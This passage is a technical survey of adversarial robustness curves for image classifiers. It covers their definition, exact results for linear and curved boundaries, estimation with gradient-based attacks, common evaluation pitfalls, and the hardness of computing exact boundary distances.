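# Robustness curves for deep neural networks: estimating them and extending them to targeted attacks

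## What a robustness curve is

A robustness curve is a graph of a classifier's error rate against the size of the changes an attacker may make to its inputs. The horizontal axis shows the perturbation size ε, the largest change allowed to any one input. The vertical axis shows the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong when each input undergoes the most harmful change of size ε or less. At ε = 0, this is the ordinary error rate. The curve never falls as ε increases, because a larger ε allows every change that a smaller one does.

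Researchers draw such curves mainly for image classifiers built from deep neural networks. Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2014 that changes too faint for a person to see can make such a network mislabel a picture, and a large literature on attacks and defences followed. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces work on this weakness back to 2004, when researchers found that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get a spam email past a linear filter.

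### Classifiers, adversarial examples and norms

A classifier is a function f that assigns each input x one label from a fixed list. For example, x could be a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, which consists of 3,072 numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, and the label might be "automobile" or "truck". A neural network usually computes a score for every label and outputs the label with the highest score. The true label y is the one marked correct in the data set.

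The decision boundary is the set of inputs where two labels tie for the highest score, so crossing it changes the output. An adversarial example is an input x + δ, where δ is a small change, for which the classifier outputs something other than y. This assumes that δ is too small to change what the picture shows, so y is still the right answer. An attack is an algorithm that searches for such a δ.

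The size of a change is usually measured with one of three norms. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all the numbers in x, the ℓ2 norm is straight-line length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single number. For δ = (0.3, −0.4), they are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. The choice of norm affects what an altered picture looks like. According to Biggio and Roli, an attack under an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ limit typically shifts all the pixels slightly, which resembles blurring, whereas an attack under an ℓ1 limit tends to change a few pixels strongly, which looks like grains of salt and pepper.

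### The boundary distance and its distribution

Fix a norm. The boundary distance of an input is the size of the smallest change that makes the prediction differ from the true label:

D(x, y) = inf { ‖δ‖ : f(x + δ) ≠ y }.

The definition uses an infimum ("inf") instead of a minimum because the classifier may still assign the true label to a point exactly on the boundary, in which case the input must move slightly past the boundary to cause an error. If the classifier already misclassifies x, no change is needed and the boundary distance is zero.

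Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, gave the curve its present name. They defined its height at ε as the probability that an input drawn at random has, within distance ε, some point to which the classifier gives a wrong label. Apart from the tie just mentioned, such a point exists exactly when the boundary distance is at most ε. The definition therefore becomes

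R(ε) = P( D(x, y) ≤ ε ),

which is the cumulative distribution function of the boundary distance. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, describe the curve in the same way, as the distribution of the shortest distances between data points and decision boundaries. The practical consequence is considerable. Anyone who knows the boundary distance of every test input has the whole curve at once and need not repeat the calculation for each ε.

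Five test inputs might have boundary distances of 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3. The classifier gets the input at distance 0 wrong even without any perturbation.

| ε | Inputs with boundary distance at most ε | R(ε) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 5 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 3 of 5 | 0.6 |
| 1.2 | 4 of 5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 5 of 5 | 1 |

The curve is flat between these values, so R(1), for example, is still 0.6. It has one step at each distinct distance, and the step's height is the share of inputs at that distance. With a test set of 10,000 images, the steps are small enough that the curve looks smooth.

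The median boundary distance is 0.5, where the curve reaches one half. The mean is the area between the curve and the horizontal line at height 1, which is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1.8 = 1.04. Averaging the five distances directly gives the same value. More than half of the mean comes from the one input at distance 3, which is a reason to look at the curve before relying on an average.

For images, the changed input should still be an image, with every pixel value inside its permitted range. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) includes this requirement in its definition. The requirement rules out some changes, so it can lengthen a boundary distance but never shorten one. Even with this requirement, the curve of any classifier that outputs at least two labels reaches 1 once ε is large enough, because the whole picture can then be replaced with one that gets a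 different label. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini and colleagues, 2019) therefore recommends extending the horizontal axis until accuracy falls to zero. The exception is a classifier that gives every input the same label, whose curve is flat because no change to an input can alter its output.

### The margin curve

Göpfert and colleagues defined a companion to the robustness curve, the margin curve, which measures changes in the prediction rather than errors. Its height at ε is the probability that some point within ε of x receives a label different from f(x), whether or not f(x) is correct. The curve starts at zero by definition. Computing it requires no true labels, so one could draw it for unlabelled pictures.

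Suppose that in the example the wrongly classified input lies 0.8 away from the nearest point where the prediction changes. The margin curve then climbs to 0.4 at ε = 0.5, to 0.6 at 0.8, to 0.8 at 1.2 and to 1 at 3. At each ε, the margin curve is lower than the robustness curve by the share of inputs that are misclassified from the outset and lie farther than ε from any change of prediction. This gap starts at R(0) and shrinks as ε grows, so the choice of curve hardly matters for a highly accurate classifier. The margin curve can mislead badly when the classifier is poor. For example, a classifier that ignores its input and always outputs the same label has a margin curve of zero everywhere, which looks like perfect robustness.

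### Rising and falling versions, and other names

Many papers plot robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right. Robust accuracy equals 1 − R(ε), so this plot is the robustness curve upside down. In the five-input example it falls from 0.8 through 0.4 and 0.2 to 0. Scionis and colleagues call it a "robustness–perturbation curve", and *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) calls it a "robustness evaluation curve". The more robust model has the higher line on a falling plot and the lower line on a rising one. R(ε) refers only to the rising version.

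Another variant, the attack success rate, also rises with ε but starts at 0 instead of R(0). *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong et al., 2019) recommended plotting accuracy or attack success rate against the perturbation size, and computed the success rate only over inputs that the classifier gets right without a perturbation. For an attack that finds an adversarial perturbation whenever one exists, this rate equals (R(ε) − R(0)) / (1 − R(0)). In the example, it is 0.5 at ε = 0.5, where R is 0.6. A reader who mistakes a success-rate plot for a robustness curve will therefore think the classifier is somewhat better than it is.

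The term is also used outside worst-case analysis. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) introduces "robustness curves" for networks under random noise, using mean squared error to measure accuracy. Random noise rarely points in the most damaging direction, so a network may look robust on such a curve and still have short boundary distances.

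### The exact case: two classes and a straight boundary

For one family of classifiers a formula gives every boundary distance. A two-class linear classifier multiplies each number in x by a fixed weight, adds the products and a constant b, and outputs the sign of the total:

f(x) = sign(w·x + b).

Its decision boundary is the set where w·x + b = 0: a straight line in two dimensions, a flat surface in more.

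To flip the sign, a change δ must shift the total by at least |w·x + b|. How much shift can δ buy for a given length? Hölder's inequality answers this. If δ has length ‖δ‖ₚ, the shift |w·δ| is at most ‖δ‖ₚ × ‖w‖_q, where q is the partner of p determined by 1/p + 1/q = 1. The norm with index q is the dual norm: ℓ∞ for ℓ1, ℓ2 for itself, ℓ1 for ℓ∞. No successful change can hence be shorter than |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q, and Risse and colleagues write down a change that attains this length in every case. For an input that the classifier gets right,

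D(x, y) = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q.

With w = (3, 4), b = 0 and x = (1, 1), the total is 7.

| Norm of the change | Dual norm of w | Boundary distance | Shortest change that reaches the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | ℓ∞: 4 | 7/4 = 1.75 | (0, −1.75) |
| ℓ2 | ℓ2: 5 | 7/5 = 1.4 | (−0.84, −1.12) |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1: 7 | 7/7 = 1 | (−1, −1) |

The last column shows the role of the dual norm. The ℓ1 norm counts a unit of change equally in every coordinate, so the best perturbation changes only the coordinate with the largest absolute weight. Under ℓ∞, changing one coordinate does not reduce how much the others can change, so the best perturbation changes all of them by the full amount. Under ℓ2, the best perturbation is parallel to w.

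The formula also settles how the curves for different norms relate. Its numerator depends on the input but not on the norm. Its denominator depends on the norm but not on the input. When one switches from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ in the example, the boundary distance of every correctly classified input shrinks by the same factor, 5/7, and the inputs that the classifier already gets wrong stay at zero in either norm. Multiplying all the distances by a constant stretches or squeezes their distribution along the horizontal axis and does nothing else. In general, for norms with indices p₁ and p₂ and duals q₁ and q₂,

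R for ℓp₁ at ε = R for ℓp₂ at cε, with c = ‖w‖_q₁ / ‖w‖_q₂.

Göpfert and colleagues proved this same-shape theorem for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Risse and colleagues extended it to all ℓp norms and gave the factor c explicitly. For w = (3, 4), the ℓ∞ curve at ε = 1, the ℓ2 curve at 1.4 and the ℓ1 curve at 1.75 have the same height for any data. The proof relies on w being the same for every input. With three or more classes, different inputs may be closest to different parts of the decision boundary, each with its own w, and then no common factor relates the curves.

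How far apart the curves are depends on how the weight in w is distributed across its entries. Göpfert and colleagues plotted the curves of two classifiers that Tsipras and colleagues had constructed to show a conflict between accuracy and robustness. One uses a single coordinate, whose value is always 1 or −1. Its w has one entry equal to 1 and zeros elsewhere, so all the dual norms equal 1 and the three curves coincide. Every correctly classified input is at distance 1 from the decision boundary, so the curve stays at the ordinary error rate until ε = 1, where it jumps to 1.

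The other classifier averages d weak signals, each normally distributed around ηy with variance 1, where the label y is 1 or −1 and η is a small positive number. Its weights all equal 1/d, so the dual norms are 1/d for ℓ1 changes, 1/√d for ℓ2 and 1 for ℓ∞. An input is therefore d times as far from the boundary in ℓ1 as in ℓ∞, which is the largest possible ratio. The classifier is accurate on unchanged inputs, but an ℓ∞ change of 2η can shift every signal against the label and move the average from near ηy to near −ηy. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, the error rate at ε = 2η exactly equals the accuracy at ε = 0, so a classifier with 95 per cent accuracy on unchanged inputs would have a 95 per cent error rate at ε = 2η.

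### Curved boundaries

The theorem fails when the decision boundary is curved. Göpfert and colleagues showed this with the classifier f(x) = sign(x₁² − x₂), whose boundary is the parabola x₂ = x₁². They chose inputs that all had ℓ2 distance 1 from the boundary but different ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distances. Two inputs below the parabola, both with true label +1, are enough to reproduce the effect.

| Input | ℓ1 distance | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance |
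|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1.207, −0.457) | 1.414 | 1 | 0.707 |

From (0, −1), the shortest path to the parabola goes straight up to its lowest point, (0, 0). This changes only one coordinate, by 1, so the path has length 1 in each norm. From (1.207, −0.457), the shortest path goes diagonally to (0.5, 0.25) and changes both coordinates by 0.707. Its length is 1.414 in the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the two changes), 1 in the ℓ2 norm (the straight-line length), and 0.707 in the ℓ∞ norm (the larger change). Neither point has a shorter path to the parabola in any of the three norms.

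If half of the data sits at each input, the ℓ2 curve jumps from 0 to 1 at ε = 1. The ℓ1 curve jumps to 0.5 at ε = 1 and to 1 at ε = 1.414, and the ℓ∞ curve makes its two jumps at ε = 0.707 and ε = 1. Stretching the ℓ2 curve cannot turn its one jump into two, so neither of the other curves is a stretched copy of it. The linear formula also explains the difference. The boundary is nearly straight close to each input's nearest point on the parabola, but its slope there differs from input to input, and so does the ratio between the norms.

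A curved boundary does not always produce such a contrast. Göpfert and colleagues obtained almost identical curves for all three norms with a third arrangement of data around the same parabola. The outcome depends on where the inputs lie relative to the boundary's bends, so we cannot infer a neural network's ℓ1 curve from its ℓ2 curve or assume that the two will differ in shape.

The ℓ∞ length of a change never exceeds its ℓ2 length, which never exceeds its ℓ1 length, so an ℓ∞ limit of ε admits every change that an ℓ2 or ℓ1 limit of ε admits. For any classifier, the ℓ∞ curve is therefore the highest at equal ε and the ℓ1 curve the lowest. (Göpfert and colleagues reverse one inequality in the sentence where they draw this conclusion, but their displayed chain of inequalities is correct.) That chain also limits how far apart the curves can be. If each input has d numbers, the ℓ1 curve at ε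 is at least as high as the ℓ2 curve at ε/√d and the ℓ∞ curve at ε/d.

Göpfert and colleagues concluded that showing robustness for ℓ∞ is enough to show it for any other ℓp norm. That is true at equal ε, but the same ε on the horizontal axis can permit much smaller changes under another norm than under ℓ∞. For small colour photographs with values from 0 to 1, a common ℓ∞ test limit is 8/255, or about 0.031. A classifier that withstands all changes within that limit also withstands all ℓ2 changes of length up to 0.031, but altering just one of a photograph's 3,072 values by 8/255 already produces a change of that length. The ℓ∞ limit permits altering all of them by 8/255, which produces a change of ℓ2 length 1.74.

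None of these norms measures how noticeable a change is to a person. Göpfert and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often use them as stand-ins for perceived difference, and that the visibility of a change depends on the picture it is applied to. No norm can capture this dependence, because a norm assigns a change the same length in every picture.

### Where the curve came from

Plots of this kind entered the field through computer security. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017, first published in a journal in 2014), Biggio, Fumera and Roli trained linear spam filters on 10,000 emails and tested them on the next 10,000. They let a simulated spammer insert or disguise up to a set number of words in each spam email, then gradually raised that limit. Because the filters were linear and recorded only whether a word was present, the best attack was easy to compute.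 It changed the words with the largest weights first. The vertical axis showed detection quality at low false-alarm rates instead of an error share, but its value at zero changes was the ordinary test result, just as R(0) is the ordinary error rate. Eight combinations of learning method and vocabulary size performed similarly without an attack. All eight fell to zero after 30 to 50 changed words, at which point every spam email passed as legitimate.

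Biggio and Roli later advocated such "security evaluation curves" for deep networks too. They objected to searching only for the smallest change that causes an error, because an attacker who is allowed a larger change will use it to produce a more confident error. This objection affects how one should simulate an attacker, but it does not alter R(ε), which counts an input if any point within distance ε of it gets a wrong label, even with low confidence.

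In 2016, *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues) gave a definition close to the modern one. It defined a network's "adversarial frequency" as the probability that the ℓ∞ distance from an input to the nearest change of prediction is at most ε. As a function of ε, this is the margin curve for ℓ∞, a name it received three years later. The paper treated it as a statistic at a chosen threshold, 20 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, and paired it with "adversarial severity", the average distance among inputs whose distance is within the threshold.

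*Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss* (Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi, 2018) plots rising "error curves" for networks of realistic size. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a 34-layer network without defences had an error rate of about 4 per cent on unaltered images and 54 per cent at an ℓ2 size of 0.1. Its median distance, where the curve crosses one half, was 0.09. The best-defended version of the network had an error rate of 12 per cent at size 0.1 and a median distance of 0.56. Unlike R(ε), an error curve gives the probability that a particular attack causes an error. It therefore describes a network together with an attack, and a weak attack makes the network look better than it is.

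Göpfert and colleagues defined the robustness curve without reference to an attack. The error rate at a fixed ε was already a standard quantity, and they took its formula from earlier work. They proposed studying it as a function of ε, named the resulting curve, and gave results on how its shape depends on the norm. Their examples were all linear classifiers or parabolas, whose boundaries are simple enough to compute exact distances to. In the paper's last sentence, they left two tasks for later work, estimating robustness curves for deep networks and extending the definition to targeted attacks. Risse and colleagues say that finding exact boundary distances for deep networks is extremely computationally demanding, if it is feasible at all. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong label, so the relevant distance is the distance to that label.

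## Estimating the curve with attacks

No known formula gives the boundary distances of a deep network, so researchers estimate its robustness curve by attacking it. A change that causes an error proves that the input's boundary distance is at most the length of that change. It does not prove that every shorter change would have failed. Write A(x, y) for the attack distance, the size of the smallest successful change that an attack found. It is either exact or too large:

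A(x, y) ≥ D(x, y).

When an attack finds no error, A is infinite and nothing follows about the boundary distance. Putting A in place of D gives the estimated curve,

R̂(ε) = share of inputs with A(x, y) ≤ ε,

and since every distance can only be too large, R̂(ε) ≤ R(ε) at each ε. The estimated curve lies on or below the true one, which makes the network look at least as robust as it is.

The five inputs in the earlier example have boundary distances of 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3. Suppose an attack finds distances of 0, 0.5, 0.6 and 1.5 for the first four and fails on the last.

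| ε | True R(ε) | Estimated R̂(ε) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.8 |

The curves always agree at ε = 0, where an ordinary accuracy test is enough. Elsewhere, searching longer can close the gap, but testing more inputs does not, because the errors in A all have the same sign and cannot cancel. Search effort is usually measured in queries, each of which is one forward or one backward pass through the network. Scionis and colleagues point out that extra queries can only tighten the estimate. This holds as long as one keeps the smallest successful perturbation for each input, whichever run produced it.

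Most attacks on deep networks follow gradients. A forward pass computes the score z of every label. A backward pass then computes how quickly some chosen quantity changes with each number in the input. One useful quantity is the lead of the true label, meaning its score minus the highest other score:

L(x) = z_y(x) − max over j ≠ y of z_j(x).

The classifier is wrong when L is negative, so the attack tries to push L below zero with as small a change as possible.

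### Repeating a fixed-budget attack

A fixed-budget attack takes ε as given and looks for any error within that limit. The standard example is projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Madry and colleagues published in 2018. It uses a loss, a number that grows as the network assigns less probability to the true label. Under an ℓ∞ limit, each iteration computes the gradient of the loss and then updates the change:

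δ ← Π( δ + α · sign(∇ loss) ).

Each number in the input moves by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then cuts any total change larger than ε back to ε and returns pixel values to their permitted range. The step uses the gradient's sign for the same reason as in the linear case, where the best ℓ∞ change moves every coordinate by the full amount. Under ℓ2, the step follows the gradient itself, and the projection shortens δ to length ε if it is longer. A single ℓ∞ step with α = ε is the fast gradient sign method. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) stresses that this method was designed for speed, not to find the smallest change.

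PGD tries to maximize the loss within the limit ε rather than find the smallest change that causes an error, so the change it returns tends to be as large as ε allows. If an input is 1/255 from the decision boundary, a run at ε = 8/255 will often still return a change of size 8/255. One run therefore gives one point on the curve, and estimating the other points requires runs at other values of ε.

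The simplest plan is to run an attack at each value of ε on a grid. With 20 values and 100 iterations per run, each iteration needing one forward and one backward pass, this takes up to 4,000 queries per input, or 40 million for a test set of 10,000 images. Working upwards from the smallest ε saves some of these queries, because an input that has already failed needs no further attack. Between grid points, the estimate should stay at its last value. Scionis and colleagues instead interpolated linearly between ten values of ε per model when they traced curves for AutoAttack, a standard sequence of four attacks built for a single ε. Linear interpolation is reasonable for comparing areas under curves, but an interpolated value can exceed the true R.

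Bisection finds a separate distance for each input. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024), a benchmark of attack programs, starts the search at ε = 1 for ℓ2 and 1/255 for ℓ∞. It doubles ε after the attack fails and halves it after the attack succeeds until it has one of each, then repeatedly tests the midpoint. For example, an attack might fail at 1/255 and 2/255 and succeed at 4/255, so the search next tries 3/255. The benchmark allows ten runs per image, and the seven that remain in this example narrow the interval's width from 2/255 to one sixty-fourth of 1/255. The ten runs share a limit of 2,000 queries, or about 200 per run.

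Only the upper end of the interval is proven. The lower end is a size at which this attack failed, and a better attack might have succeeded there. Even so, when Cinà and colleagues ran the method with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, it ranked at or near the top for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. But on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the ℓ1 version took about three times as long as a minimum-norm attack of nearly equal strength.

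### Searching for the smallest change

A minimum-norm attack needs no ε. It tries to solve

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to L(x + δ) < 0,

and returns one distance per input, so a single run yields the whole estimated curve. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, prefer such attacks for evaluation for this reason. The price is a harder problem. Whether a label is wrong is a yes-or-no matter with no useful gradient, so each method needs a substitute for that condition.

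DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published in 2016, treats the network as linear near the current point. For every wrong label j it computes the distance to a tie with the true label,

( z_y − z_j ) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_j‖₂,

which is the exact formula for a linear classifier applied to the difference of two scores. It steps to the nearest of these imagined boundaries, recomputes the gradients there and repeats until the label changes. DeepFool is quick, but it stops at the first error it meets and makes no attempt to shorten the change afterwards.

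Carlini and Wagner replaced the condition with a penalty. For an attack that accepts any wrong label, their objective is

minimise ‖δ‖ + c · max( L(x + δ), 0 ).

The ℓ2 version uses the squared length of the perturbation. While the classifier still ranks the true label first, the penalty pulls the input towards the decision boundary. Once the classifier is wrong, the penalty is zero and, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains, the algorithm directly minimises the distance to the original input. The original formulation targets a chosen wrong label and uses a correspondingly different penalty.

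The constant c sets how much weight the objective gives to success relative to length. For example, if the input is a single number and its lead of 1 falls by 2 for each unit of change δ, the boundary is at δ = 0.5 and the objective is δ² + c · max(1 − 2δ, 0). With c = 0.3, the minimum is at δ = 0.3, where a lead of 0.4 remains, so the attack fails. When c is at least 0.5, the minimum is exactly on the boundary.

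A large c does no harm in this example, but in a network it makes the penalty dominate the early steps, so the search crosses the boundary wherever it can and largely ignores length. When Carlini and Wagner plotted the effect on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, though with longer changes. They therefore look for the smallest c that works, raising it after a failure and lowering it after a success. In 70 per cent of cases, the resulting change was within 5 per cent of the shortest one that the same attack found with any c, and in 98 per cent of cases it was within 30 per cent. Because this compares the attack only with itself, the figures don't measure how far away the boundary really was.

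The search takes a lot of computation. In their comparison of penalties, Carlini and Wagner ran 10,000 iterations for each of 20 values of c, or 200,000 iterations per attack. Cinà and colleagues had to fit the entire search into 2,000 queries to compare it with other methods.

Carlini and Wagner also had to keep pixel values between 0 and 1. They wrote each changed pixel as ½(tanh w + 1) and searched over w, which can take any value while the pixel stays in range. This avoids clipping the pixel values after each step, which can disrupt optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next.

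### Adjusting the radius during the search

The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) of Pintor and colleagues does away with c. It keeps a current limit ε, takes projected-gradient steps inside it, and changes the limit as it goes. Each iteration first updates ε:

- If the attack has not yet succeeded, ε becomes ‖δ‖ₚ + L / ‖∇L‖_q, the current length plus the linear estimate of the remaining distance, with q the dual index from the linear formula.
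- If the current point causes an error, the attack stores it if it is the shortest so far and reduces ε by a fraction γ, never leaving ε above the shortest length found.
- If an earlier point succeeded but the current one does not, ε grows by the fraction γ.

The attack then moves δ a distance α against the gradient of L, shortens δ to length ε if it is longer, and keeps the pixel values in the allowed range. Both γ and α decrease over the run along half a cosine wave, which reduces oscillation across the boundary. *HO-FMN* (2024), a later study of how to tune the attack, describes a version that starts with no limit on the length of δ, to allow free exploration in the first steps.

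FMN is based on DDN, an ℓ2 attack that also adjusts its limit but always rescales the change to exactly that length. According to Pintor and colleagues, this rescaling hampers exploration under other norms, especially those that favour changing few pixels. In their own tests on 1,000 images per data set, FMN matched the best ℓ2 attacks and generally beat the other attacks it was compared with under the other norms.

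APGDmin, which Scionis and colleagues introduced in 2026, applies the same idea to APGD. It sets its first radius from the linear estimate, then shrinks the radius towards the best length after a success and expands it after a failure, so one run replaces the repeated runs of a bisection. The step size changes in proportion to the radius, and at set checkpoints the attack can also halve the step size and restart from the best adversarial example so far.

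The parabola from the earlier example can illustrate such a search because the correct answer is known. The input (1.207, −0.457) has an ℓ2 boundary distance of 1, and the lead is L = x₁² − x₂. At the start, L is 1.914 and its gradient has length 2.613, so the first limit is 1.914 / 2.613 = 0.733. The table follows the FMN rules with illustrative settings. The limit changes by 5, 3, 2 and 1 per cent after the first success, and the step length falls from 1 to 0.1.

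| Iteration | Limit ε | Lead after the step | Result | Shortest success so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.733 | 0.458 | failure | none |
| 2 | 1.047 | −0.017 | success | 1.047 |
| 3 | 0.994 | 0.013 | failure | 1.047 |
| 4 | 1.024 | −0.031 | success | 1.024 |
| 5 | 1.004 | −0.004 | success | 1.004 |
| 6 | 0.994 | 0.009 | failure | 1.004 |

The first estimate is too short because the lead falls more slowly as the input approaches the parabola. The next estimate, made from the new point, overshoots slightly. Later iterations move the point along the boundary towards (0.5, 0.25), the boundary point nearest the original input, and the attack returns a length of 1.004. Starting from the same input, DeepFool reaches the boundary at a length of about 1.07 because it doesn't go back to search for a shorter perturbation.

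### What goes wrong

A network can withstand an attack because the attack searched badly. A common cause is a masked gradient, which is close to zero or points in an unhelpful direction even though a boundary lies nearby. Suppose there are two labels and the true one's raw score leads by 20. The network then gives the true label a probability within about two billionths of 1, so a loss computed from probabilities is almost flat. Carlini and Wagner compared a penalty based on raw scores with the same formula applied to probabilities. The score version succeeded in all 1,000 test cases under every condition, while the probability version succeeded in between 18 and 83 per cent, depending on which wrong label they aimed for and how they enforced the pixel range.

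Using raw scores, as FMN does, fixes this kind of masking. It does not help with a defence that first rounds the pixel values, because rounding has a zero gradient almost everywhere. Testing such a defence requires attacks that use only the network's outputs, or an attack designed for that particular defence. Scionis and colleagues concede that their attacks, which are all gradient-based, cannot test these defences faithfully. FMN can partly avoid the problem by starting from an image that the network already labels differently and running a binary search along the line between that image and the original input, with ten steps by default. This gives a valid attack distance without a gradient, though often a large one.

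Too few steps or a badly chosen step size can also leave the attack distance too large, because steps that are too long keep jumping over the nearest part of the boundary and steps that are too short never reach it. The remedy is to shrink the steps during the run, then double the number of iterations and check whether R̂ rises. If it does, the first run was too short. Even if R̂ stays the same, the search may have settled in a local minimum, where every small adjustment gives a worse result although a shorter change exists elsewhere. Restarting from random points near the input can find some of these shorter changes.

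Many attack programs return the last point they visited, which can discard a better result. In the example above, the last point is a failure, although the attack had found a success at 1.004 one iteration earlier. Returning the most recent success doesn't fully fix this, because a later successful perturbation can be longer than an earlier one. Cinà and colleagues solved the problem by wrapping the network in code that checks every query and stores the adversarial example with the shortest perturbation. When an attack exceeds its allowance, the wrapper returns correct predictions and zero gradients, which halts the search without any change to the attack's own code.

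When an attack is run separately at each ε, it can succeed at a small ε and fail at a larger one. The smaller change is still allowed under the larger limit, but the second run took a different path. Suppose an attack on two images breaks only image A at 2/255 and only image B at 4/255. Plotting the two success rates gives 50 per cent at both sizes, while carrying A's success forward gives the correct rate of 100 per cent at 4/255. This has to be done for each input separately, because forcing the plotted curve to be non-decreasing would leave it at 50 per cent.

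Finally, the program may be faulty. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and reported five programming errors, including crashes in DeepFool and in FMN for ℓ0, the count of changed entries. Unsuitable default settings harmed results as much. One library's APGD made five random starts instead of the original's one, so it used up its queries before it could try smaller values of ε, and it dropped from among the best ℓ1 attacks to among the worst.

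A simple check is to remove the limit on ε, which should bring the success rate to 100 per cent. One library's version of the Brendel and Bethge attack, which follows the decision boundary, reached only 38 per cent under ℓ2 on the CIFAR-10 models. To test whether the distances are also close to the minimum, one can run the attack on a linear classifier and compare its output with the exact formula. One can also pass every reported adversarial example through the network again and confirm its label, pixel range and perturbation size, because false successes are the only mistakes that can lift the estimated curve above the true one.

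### Early measurements on deep networks

In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) used DeepFool to track distances during training. After each pass over the training data, they attacked 1,000 random training images and 1,000 random test images under ℓ2 and ℓ∞. When DeepFool failed on an image, they added random noise and tried again until it succeeded. The bound then holds only if the distance is measured from the original image, so that it includes the noise.

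Their main results come from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothing. The average distance jumped after the first pass and then declined, even late in training when accuracy barely changed. Training and test images behaved alike. The decline was much weaker under adversarial training, in which PGD examples replaced half of each batch. On MNIST, adversarial training nearly doubled the average ℓ2 distance. Images that the network misclassified lay closer to a change of prediction than the others. (Mickisch and colleagues measured distance to any change of prediction, so their data correspond to the margin curve.)

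Mickisch and colleagues conclude that the decision boundary moves towards the images during ordinary training. The small distances late in training are secure evidence that the boundary is close by then, but the larger distances early on are weaker evidence. DeepFool gives only an upper limit on the distance, so a measurement of 2 is compatible with a true distance of 1, and the attack may have been less accurate earlier in training. The comparison with adversarial training has the same weakness. They call for checks with other strong attacks or with formal proofs. The concern is real, since versions of DeepFool later ranked among the five weakest ℓ2 and ℓ∞ entries that Cinà and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10.

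Risse and colleagues estimated full robustness curves later the same year, to compare models across all perturbation sizes. They state that their attacks bound the true curve from below, and then call the estimate a "robustness curve". For ℓ2 they ran the Carlini–Wagner attack from Foolbox, a public library of attacks. They raised the number of search steps for the constant c from the default 5 to 10 because this gave better results in their trials. For ℓ∞ they used PGD from the same library with its default settings.

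The networks were small even for 2020. Each had two convolutional layers, which apply small filters across the picture, followed by a layer of 100 units and an output layer. The first convolutional layer had 16 filters and the second had 32. Five of the six data sets contained images: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, German traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. The sixth, on human activity recognition, had 561 numbers per example. Unless they noted otherwise, Risse and colleagues attacked every example in the test set, using a machine with two consumer graphics cards.

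The paper uses a single attack for each norm, so it has no way to identify inputs on which that attack did badly. Adding more attacks would have multiplied the computation required, which the paper already lists as a limitation. According to the paper, approximating the curves for state-of-the-art classifiers and large data sets takes a great deal of computation because every input needs a strong attack that searches for its smallest adversarial change.

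## How far attack-based curves lie from the true ones

Attack-based curves lie on or below the true ones, but the size of the gap has to be measured. On networks with up to some tens of thousands of weights, an exact solver can often compute the boundary distance, so researchers can compare the two curves directly. On much larger networks, exact solving takes too long, and researchers can only compare attacks with each other.

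### Why exact distances are hard to compute

Many image classifiers consist of weighted sums and ReLUs, units that output max(a, 0) for an input a. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) proved that for such classifiers it is NP-complete to decide whether some input within distance ε of a given one gets a different label. A proposed adversarial example is quick to check, but no known method always finds one, if one exists, in time polynomial in the size of the problem, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. The result holds for every ℓp norm and for attacks that aim at one chosen wrong label. It extends a 2017 theorem by Katz and colleagues about proving linear properties of ReLU networks.

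The proof relies on the fact that ReLUs can do logic. With 1 for true and 0 for false,

not a = 1 − a,
a and b = ReLU(a + b − 1),
a or b or c = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c).

A network can therefore evaluate any formula used in 3SAT, the standard NP-complete problem of deciding whether a list of three-term "or" clauses can all be true at once. A simplified version of the argument uses a network that treats every input number above one half as true and every other number as false, and that outputs one label if the formula is true and another if it is false. The starting input has every number equal to one half, so every variable is false. If the formula is true there, the problem is solved. If not, an ℓ∞ change of at most one half can produce every combination of true and false, so an adversarial example exists within that distance of this input exactly when some combination makes the formula true.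 This means a fast exact attack would also solve 3SAT quickly.

This is a worst-case result. Marro and Lombardi chose the networks to suit the proof, whether or not training would produce them. The theorem explains why no exact method is fast on all networks, but it does not show how well ordinary attacks work on trained ones.

### How an exact solver works

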